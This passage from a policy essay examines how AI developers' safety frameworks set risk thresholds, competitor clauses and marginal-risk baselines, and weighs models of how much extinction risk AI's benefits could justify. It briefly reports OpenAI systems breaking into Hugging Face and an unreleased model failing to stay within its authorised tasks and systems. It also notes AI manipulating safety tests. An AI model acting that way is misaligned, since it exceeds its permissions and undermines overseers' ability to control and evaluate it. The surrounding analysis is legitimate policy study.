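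Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. It said that some safeguards do society little good unless all the leading companies use them, so its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Under this wording, DeepMind could hold back a safeguard because a competitor had declined to adopt a similar one, even if that competitor had released nothing dangerous.

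Meta's February 2025 framework built a comparison with other models into its threshold. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. Read literally, this commitment does not cover a Meta model if a rival's model already makes the same attack possible. Meta's limit could therefore loosen each time another company released a more dangerous model, even if Meta never invoked an exception.

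Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is based on the past pace of progress. One way to cross it is for AI to double the fastest pace that developers sustained without much help from AI. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, the doubled rate is two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold increase. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI only keeps progress at its old pace, even if progress would have been half as fast without AI. Anthropic set the rule this way because it wants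 to detect runaway acceleration, and in this case the old trend might simply continue.

| Developer | Comparison used in its thresholds | How competitors can affect its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 for biological and chemical threats; its researchers' output in 2024 for AI research | It may adjust requirements after a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections |
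| Anthropic | AI models of 2023 for novel weapons; past pace of progress for AI research | It may justify going ahead partly by the risks that other developers' models pose |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Pace of progress in 2020–24 for AI research | Its use of some safeguards may depend on whether others use them |
| Meta (February 2025) | Whatever else could enable the same attack | A rival's dangerous model can make Meta's no longer the unique cause |

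### Why Anthropic stopped promising an absolute limit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that since the first version in 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

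Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that if one careful company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it makes no unconditional promise to follow the industry recommendations itself.

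Supporters and critics disagree about how much this changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, notes that earlier versions always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because the earlier versions did include an exception in case competitors behaved badly, but Anthropic gave up the promise before competitors had done what it feared.

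The new policy does restrict how Anthropic can use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because rivals would pose similar risks anyway, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how much the comparison influenced its decision. It must also set out the benefits of going ahead and the steps it has taken to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total risk. Readers can therefore see at least a judgement of both the absolute and the marginal risk, which a policy based only on marginal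 risk would not guarantee.

Anthropic also commits to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The second commitment could tighten standards across the industry, but it does not apply if even one of those competitors is reckless. Neither commitment requires a delay in a close race between careful and careless developers, although Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might still pause in such cases.

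### Before AI or after it

A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with the technology of 2021 or 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline is the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 study of developers' safety policies, found that companies did not consistently specify which they meant. A single label would not be enough for Anthropic's current policy, under which the company compares its models with those of 2023 when testing for novel weapons, but may decide to go ahead by comparing itself with its competitors at the time.

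The 2025 study warns that under post-AI baselines, each model can look safe by itself while the total risk becomes unacceptable, just as risk builds up when a regulator lets each new product be slightly riskier than the last. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen gave the same warning in 2025, comparing the industry to a boiling frog, which supposedly fails to notice the water around it slowly getting hotter. Unlike the frog, a developer that tests each model can notice the total risk rising, but a post-AI rule gives it no reason to act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites Alaga and Chen and lists developers' mixed baselines among the difficulties in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

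Pre-AI baselines have problems too. To measure how much a model helps, researchers often give one group the model and another only older tools, then compare their results. In 2026 it is hard to find a control group that works as people did in 2021, because search engines now answer many questions with AI. Better-protected software or faster detection of disease outbreaks might also make an attack harder than it was in 2023, and a comparison that ignores these defences could overstate the danger.

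A threshold based on 2023 also does not distinguish between models that have already crossed it. Suppose a rule allows an increase of two percentage points over 2023, and one model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 6 per cent while the next raises it from 1 to 7. Both models fail, but a developer deciding whether to replace the first with the second still needs to know that the change adds one point. A developer can therefore report both the pre-AI comparison, which shows how much danger AI has added so far, and the post-AI comparison, which shows how much the next release would add.

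### Does one more dangerous model matter?

The case for judging a model by its marginal risk resembles Huber's argument that regulators should compare a new product with those it would replace. If anyone can already download a model that gives instructions for making a poison, withholding a second model that gives the same instructions protects almost no one and deprives honest users of its benefits.

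The argument that a company may release a dangerous model because an equally dangerous one already exists is most convincing when the first developer has published its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because nobody can recall every copy. If the first model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can still strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it. If a second company then releases an equally dangerous model, those steps become less useful because both companies would have to act.

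The argument is much weaker for accidents that AI systems cause by themselves. An attacker who already has one capable model gains little from another. But if two companies each run a system that might escape human control, the second system adds another chance of an escape, even if it is no more capable than the first.

The arithmetic is also a problem when several developers could cause the same catastrophe. Suppose three developers each run a separate risk of causing a disaster that can happen only once. One developer's marginal risk is the amount by which the total risk would fall if only that developer stopped.

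| Each developer's risk | Total risk from all three | Marginal risk of each | Sum of the three marginal risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 0.98% | 2.94% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 8.1% | 24.3% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 3.2% | 9.6% |

In the last row, each developer can truthfully say that stopping would lower the total risk by only 3.2 percentage points, although together they make the disaster almost certain. These individual reductions add up to nearly 90 points less than the total risk. Beyond a certain level of danger, each company's marginal risk falls as the industry gets more dangerous. Real developers use similar methods, so their systems would probably fail for similar reasons, which would make each marginal risk smaller still.

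The marginal figures in the first row are accurate, but they don't help the developers much. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so each is responsible for a large share of the total risk. If the total risk of a global catastrophe is 3 per cent, three companies sharing it equally would each account for about 1 per cent, which few people would accept from a single chemical works or power station.

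Measuring marginal risk also means taking the other developers' behaviour as given. Each of the three can cite the other two as a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stop. A company can also reduce the marginal risk of each release, without slowing down, by releasing models more often in smaller steps. If ten companies each add a small permitted amount of risk every month, the total rises ten times as fast as any one company's rule allows.

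These objections are strongest when a government uses marginal risk to decide what to permit. A single company cannot stop its competitors, so it has reason to ask what its own restraint would achieve. A government controls the total risk from developers in its territory because it can stop all of them. It faces the company's problem only with developers abroad, which is a reason to seek international agreement before concluding that restraint is pointless.

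### What European and Californian rules compare

The European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk", and so needing the closest attention, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Koessler and colleagues regard such computing-power thresholds as a useful first filter because computing power is easy to measure and forecast, but they consider it a very imperfect guide to danger.

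Developers of these models can show that they comply with the Act by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code requires each signatory to set its own criteria in advance for which risks it will accept, mostly in terms of capabilities, and to hold back a model whose risks it does not find acceptable.

The Code also contains a relative test, somewhat like the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as an existing one. A developer can avoid some duties, such as bringing in independent evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities must not exceed the reference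 model's by more than a negligible margin of error.

These conditions limit how far a post-AI baseline can drift. A developer must also know the reference model well, including how it works and how its safeguards perform, so its own earlier models are easier to use than a competitor's secret one. The comparison reduces testing, but it does not make a model acceptable if the developer has already found its risks unacceptable. The Code is more lenient about older models, which can serve as references although nobody assessed them under it.

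The European baseline is less clear for what the Act calls "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education. Their providers must take account of the "state of the art" when they manage risks. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found the Commission's draft definition of this phrase nearly circular, because it left unclear whether technical standards should follow the state of the art or determine it.

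California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, contains a pre-AI baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model's answer adds no catastrophic risk.

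The law otherwise relies on the developers' own limits. Large developers must publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so it can weaken the standard that the law enforces against it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document that matched its practices to the Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

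### Proposed numbers, and the difficulty of checking them

Some critics want regulators to set absolute limits, as they do for aircraft. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set risk tolerances through a democratic process, because a tolerance represents what society will accept. They suggest that developers could state a limit before precise estimates are possible, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They use 10 per cent to illustrate the form of a limit and do not defend it as the right number.

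Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a far stricter limit, which would require developers to show that the yearly chance of human extinction from their systems is below roughly 1 in 100 million. With 8 billion people alive, that limit equals an expected 80 deaths a year. It is a hundred times lower than the yearly risk of death that Britain's HSE treats as broadly acceptable for an individual. A stricter figure is easy to defend, because HSE's figure concerns one person's death, while extinction would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from the accident.

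No developer could show from experience alone that it meets Russell's limit. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a yearly risk is below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million accident-free years. Showing that it is below even the 10 per cent limit would take 29. Developers replace their models within months, and a safe record for an old model is weak evidence about a more capable one.

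Aircraft engineers cannot test their one-in-a-billion target directly either. But they know from long experience how often pumps, sensors and engines fail, and they can calculate how often several would fail together. They can also use accident statistics to check whether past calculations were roughly right. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model and no accident statistics for a global catastrophe.

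Campos and colleagues propose breaking each possible disaster into steps and asking experts to estimate each step's probability, with the help of tests on the model. For example, experts could judge which cybersecurity task a model would have to master to add 10 percentage points to a criminal gang's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company. But errors in the estimates multiply across the steps. If a disaster needs four steps and experts give each a 10 per cent chance, the estimated chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000. If the true chance of each step is 30 per cent, the real chance is about 1 in 120, or 81 times higher.

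AI may also become better at detecting and manipulating tests, so Anthropic does not guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendation on systems that might sabotage human decisions. It has moved away from fixed lists of safeguards for future models. It recommends that each developer in the industry make "a strong argument" that its systems will not cause catastrophic harm, ideally to an outside body that decides whether the argument is good enough. This avoids false precision, but two reviewers could disagree about the same argument with no numerical threshold to settle it.

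Nobody can measure such small risks, so the effect of Russell's limit would depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. If developers must show that they meet the limit, as Russell intends, they probably cannot release their most capable systems until they find a new way to establish safety. If regulators must instead show that a developer has breached it, they probably cannot stop anything. Huber complained that putting the burden on makers of ordinary products kept useful goods off the market, but that complaint is weaker when the harm is irreversible and falls on everyone.

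### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in the company's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, said that stronger monitoring and containment had become more urgent because of the evidence about Astra and another incident, in which OpenAI's AI systems had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

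Some of these precautions require a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A competitor without such monitoring can use the same resources to make its models more capable, and competitor clauses are meant to relieve this kind of pressure.

OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework while its models were reaching the framework's limits. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the document dated from 2023 and that the company described the changes as part of a wider tightening of its standards. A developer has good reasons to revise rules it wrote before it had seen the systems they govern, but a limit it can rewrite as its models approach it is fixed only as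 long as the developer wants. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already argued that the document was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance.

On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at the critical level, the highest capability threshold. This led it to add safeguards that made the public version refuse advanced requests about hacking. OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient and began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A risk threshold would have required OpenAI to state how much danger remained after the safeguards and to compare that with a limit it had chosen earlier.

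Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems OpenAI had authorised. Competitors were still releasing new models, so the decision shows that a developer can withhold a model on its own standard even in a close race. But OpenAI published no figure for how often a model may exceed its authority, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard if a competitor released a model with the same fault.

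## Can expected benefits justify a risk of catastrophe from AI?

Published calculations of how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify range from close to zero to more than 90 per cent. Most of the variation depends on whether a calculation assumes that AI would lengthen people's lives or only make them richer, and on whether it counts future generations. The calculations also assume that it is permissible for someone to accept such a gamble on behalf of everyone else.

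### Surgery for a fatal condition

People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his warnings about human extinction, rejects that comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. She may die in surgery, but she will die within months without it, and if the operation succeeds she gains many healthy years. Everyone now alive will also die eventually. About 170,000 people die each day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them.

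Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it:

1. The average person alive today has about 40 years left.
2. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.
3. If the launch fails, which has probability *x*, everyone dies at once.
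4. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means that *x* must be below about 97 per cent.

This is an ex ante argument because it concerns each person's prospects before the launch. If the risk is 97 per cent, life expectancy is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years. That is two years more than without the launch, even though there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies.

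A general formula covers other assumptions. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of life before and after. Launching immediately raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

In the basic case, *m*₀ is 1/40, *m*₁ is 1/1,400 and quality stays the same, so the limit is again 97 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 per cent.

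The result depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The model also assumes that everyone shares in the gain. If only one person in ten will get the new medicine, and nobody knows who, life expectancy after a successful launch is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the limit falls to 77 per cent. Somebody who knows that she will never get the medicine gains no extra years, so her limit is zero.

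Death may not be the worst outcome. Online critics of the paper pointed out that a failed launch might leave people alive but in permanent servitude, which would lower the tolerable risk. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

### A limit that moves with the death rate

Bostrom's limit is a moving baseline because it depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. The table applies his formula to two possible gains, assuming quality of life stays the same.

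| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking for 60 years | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% |
| 50 | 17% | 96.4% |
| 60 | None | 95.7% |
| 200 | None | 85.7% |

If ordinary medicine gave people ten more years of life, the tolerable risk for the smaller gain would fall from 33 to 17 per cent. The tolerable risk for the larger gain would hardly change, because 50 years is still a small fraction of 1,400.

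The limit also loosens when life gets more dangerous. If a war or an epidemic cut people's remaining years from 40 to 20, a developer offering 60 years could justify a 67 per cent risk instead of 33 per cent. Unlike the overdose deaths that loosened the American nuclear safety goal, this would leave each person with fewer years to lose.

However, AI companies might cause the danger themselves. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and he counts this as a reason to wait less. A growing danger is a good reason to accept a risky remedy sooner, but it is a poor excuse for a company that caused the danger and now wants to do something riskier.

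### How long to wait

A developer can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 per cent of them die in each year of delay. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a constant proportion each year, at a continuous rate *r*. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*), or immediately if it is already lower. Some examples are in the table.

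| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 50% |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

If the risk of catastrophe from launching AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points, which is well worth the delay. After nine years the risk is about 19 per cent, and another year would remove only about 2 points. During that year 2.5 per cent of people would die, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch and lived for centuries, so the expected loss from waiting would be about as large as the gain.

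In the model, the best wait before launch is short when safety work goes very quickly, because the work is soon done, and also when it goes very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The second result is uncomfortable because launching superintelligence at a 50 per cent risk is then the better choice in the model if researchers hardly know how to make it safer.

Better ordinary medicine affects the choice of how long to wait before launching AI more than the choice between launching now and never launching. In the same example, if people had 80 years left to live instead of 40, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to 15.3, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to 10.

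Bostrom then considers people who discount the future, valuing a year of life less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. In the choice between launching now and never launching, discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. It also lengthens the best wait in the example, to 11.3 years. But if life after the launch would be far better than life now, discounting shortens the best wait, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

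Many people also value each extra year less than the one before. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. At the level of caution Bostrom takes from health economics, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times a life of 40 years, rather than 35 times, and the limit becomes 93 per cent. Discounting therefore makes much more difference than this caution does.

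In a more detailed model, he separates the time it takes to build superintelligence from any pause before its wide release. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest at the start of the pause, when they can first study the real system. In many scenarios, the best plan is to build quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests during the pause help only if developers are willing to delay the launch when the system fails them.

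Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people already alive, and leaves future generations for later work. He also states that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. A badly designed pause could move development to more secretive countries or to the military, or turn into a permanent ban.

### Would greater wealth be worth the risk?

Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. The numbers below come from his working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). A journal published a later version as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

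Jones starts from what Americans pay to reduce small risks of death, which implies that they value a year of life at about $250,000. That is about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption, since the gain of 10 per cent is ten times the risk of 1 per cent. As growth makes people richer, they value life more, so eventually they should stop using AI.

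How soon they should stop depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, however rich people already are. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so satisfaction has an upper limit.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
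|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, using the AI for another year is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six years' consumption, so for all of these values of γ, people should not use the AI at all.

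In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three possible benefits.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
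| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. In Jones's numbers, people's satisfaction is now 6 and cannot exceed 7. If it would otherwise stay at 6, infinite wealth would be worth a risk *x* as long as (1 − *x*) × 7 was more than 6, which means *x* must be below 14 per cent. But the economy would also grow without AI, and after discounting, that growth would provide half of the possible gain. The tolerable risk is therefore only about 7 per cent. A dangerous technology justifies less risk when people can expect more progress without it.

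Longer life raises the tolerable risk so much because extra years don't lose their value in the way that extra wealth does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and raises the tolerable risk above 25 per cent even when γ is 3. Bostrom's undiscounted formula would allow a 50 per cent risk for the same improvement.

The risks some AI executives have mentioned fall between these limits. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have said in interviews that the chance of catastrophe is roughly 10 to 25 per cent. In Jones's model, if γ is 2 or more, no amount of wealth justifies a 10 per cent risk, but a dependable doubling of life expectancy does. An executive who believes these estimates therefore needs to show that the medical gains are likely and that nobody could get them more safely.

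### Does faster progress reduce the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can make humanity more likely to survive. Some risks come from living at a particular stage of technology, such as one where people can make deadly viruses but cannot yet detect them quickly. If this stage carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year and lasts 50 years, humanity has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving it. If all technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to about 78 per cent.

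Richer societies also spend more on safety, so the danger may rise at first and then fall. In the paper's main simulation, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead adds about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument for speed is weaker when the risk comes from developing something new. If doubling the pace also doubles the yearly risk, people face a 2 per cent risk each year for 25 years instead of 1 per cent for 50, and their chance of survival stays at about 60 per cent. If it quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because developers skip tests, that chance falls to about 36 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that moving faster could raise or lower the overall danger from risks of this kind.

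A race to build superintelligence looks more like this second kind of risk. The paper also considers faster progress in technology generally, including vaccines and other defences, whereas AI companies are speeding up one technology. Its optimistic conclusion depends on governments severely restricting dangerous technologies once they can afford to, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they are not arguing against such regulation.

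### Future generations

The mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed that Bostrom counted only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom cannot escape responsibility by calling the results mere calculations from one point of view, since policymakers may act on them. Bostrom has replied to similar critics that ethics is complicated, and that it helps to work out what each plausible view implies before combining them. He added that governments already care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live in future millennia.

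Most people care at least a little about what happens after they die. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction would end a human history that might otherwise last for a very long time.

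Even modest concern for later generations changes Bostrom's results. One online critic reran the model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to protect those who come later. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, people who care only about themselves would do best to wait about 9 years and launch at a 32 per cent risk, with a life expectancy of 774 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16 per cent.

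Giving future people more weight can lower or raise the tolerable risk of catastrophe. In Jones's model, if AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk falls to zero as that weight grows, because an endless future is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate permanently, more weight on the future raises the tolerable risk above 90 per cent in one of his examples, because every later generation would live longer too.

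That second result assumes that the only alternative to taking AI's risk now is never having longer lives. If people could reach the same death rate a century later by safer means, nearly all future generations would still benefit, and there would be little reason to risk their existence. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. An online extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), adds the option of pausing. Houlden reported in August 2025 that after he corrected an error in his code, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

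### Could people have the gains more safely?

Before risking catastrophe for the medical benefits of superintelligence, we should ask whether medical research could provide them without it, just as a patient offered a dangerous operation should first ask whether tablets would work. Several online critics complained that Bostrom gave this alternative too little attention. They noted that he examines what would happen if death rates fell, but not how likely this is over the next few decades.

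Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer delay, even before it happens. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer AI launch would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years at today's death rates. But he doubts that medicine will improve so quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

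He may be right about the pace, but AI systems can be useful in medical research without being able to escape human control. Narrower systems might provide some of the benefits that executives promise from superintelligence, at much lower risk. If so, those benefits cannot justify the extra danger of superintelligence.

### The old, the young and the worst off

People with little time left have the most to gain from an early launch. The table assumes that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and that each person's yearly chance of death stays constant.

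| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 14 years | 11% |
| 40 | 9 years | 19% |
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |

If developers launch when it suits the oldest group, the youngest face a 48 per cent chance of losing about 70 years each, but only about a quarter of the oldest will live to see the launch if developers wait until it suits the youngest.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it fails, more to gain if it succeeds, and less time to wait. He disputes the objection that the old have already had their share of life, using the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50. With only one dose available, he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger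 claim to it.

His example leaves out the most important difference, which is how long each person would have lived. Both patients would die at the same age without the treatment, but a failed launch would kill a child at 10 and her grandmother at 80. Someone who cares about the total length of each person's life has reason to protect the child from that outcome.

Bostrom accepts that it would be best to wait much longer if extra years had little value after about 70, but he rejects that view, since people may think 70 years are enough only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not that they would accept a large risk to their grandchildren to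 live longer.

### When everyone is at risk at once

Suppose one technology will certainly kill a randomly chosen tenth of humanity, while another has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone. Each gives every person a 10 per cent chance of death. Jones's model treats them as equivalent. He notes that many people would not, and that adopting their view could lead to stricter limits.

Bostrom's formula has the same feature. One online critic imagined a plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the plan monstrous, but the formula rates it the same as a 97 per cent risk of extinction. The critic thought the extinction risk was even worse, because extinction would leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the formula shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people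 by lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing technology to advance is not.

In one respect, universal harm is easier to defend than scattered deaths. In the earlier million-person example, the ten who died could complain that others profited from their deaths. If everybody lives or dies together, nobody benefits from someone else's death. A supporter of the ex post reading can therefore no longer compare victims with survivors, which is the comparison that made scattered deaths so hard to justify.

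But the argument that progress compensates its victims is also much weaker here. Earl told Losee that he would share in the general good, and Losee went on living in an industrial country after his buildings were gone. After a universal catastrophe, there would be no general good to share. No fund could pay the victims' families, and no later generation would have safer machines because of what happened to them. Any compensation would have to reach people before the catastrophe, so a benefit promised for after a successful launch could not compensate them.

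Society learned from railway and air crashes, but nobody would survive extinction caused by AI to correct a wrong estimate of the risk. Tests and smaller accidents can reveal some faults in AI systems beforehand. Most of Bostrom's results assume that the starting risk and the rate of safety progress are known. Developers who used the same formulas but mistook a 50 per cent risk for 10 per cent would launch far too early.

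Finally, risks that everyone shares don't average out. A government that approves thousands of small projects can predict the total harm fairly well, and Hicks expected that people who lost from one change would usually gain from others. With a single AI launch, everyone gets the same result, either success or catastrophe, and further launches make extinction more likely. If developers release ten systems, each with an independent 5 per cent risk of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten is about 60 per cent.

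### Who may accept the gamble?

The comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen her life. A company that launched superintelligence would expose 8 billion people to the risk, including those who had refused and children too young to consent.

Häggström makes consent his central demand. He doubts that most people care only about the length and quality of their own lives, and he suspects that the average person would be baffled by an offer to live to 1,000 in exchange for a chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, though he cites no survey. Bostrom points out that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, partly because they may misjudge the facts. He also thinks the effects of people's concern for one another roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a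 delay for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want haste for their grandparents' sake. This argument covers only concern for the living, so it does not address people who care about humanity's future.

Supporters of an early launch can reply that a ban is also imposed on people who never agreed to it. Somebody dying of cancer might gladly take a 10 per cent risk for a cure, and she could die if healthier people veto the launch. Her complaint is serious, and Keating's argument that avoiding injury matters more than providing benefits does not fully answer it, because the benefit she wants is to avoid death. But she is asking others to risk their lives to save hers, and a doctor could not impose that risk on even one unwilling bystander, however much the patient needed help.

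If every person on Earth had a veto, nobody could launch superintelligence, and Häggström concedes that this might be too strict. He proposes requiring informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. A majority would be a much better authority than a few executives with unchecked power, although its vote would still not mean that each person had consented.

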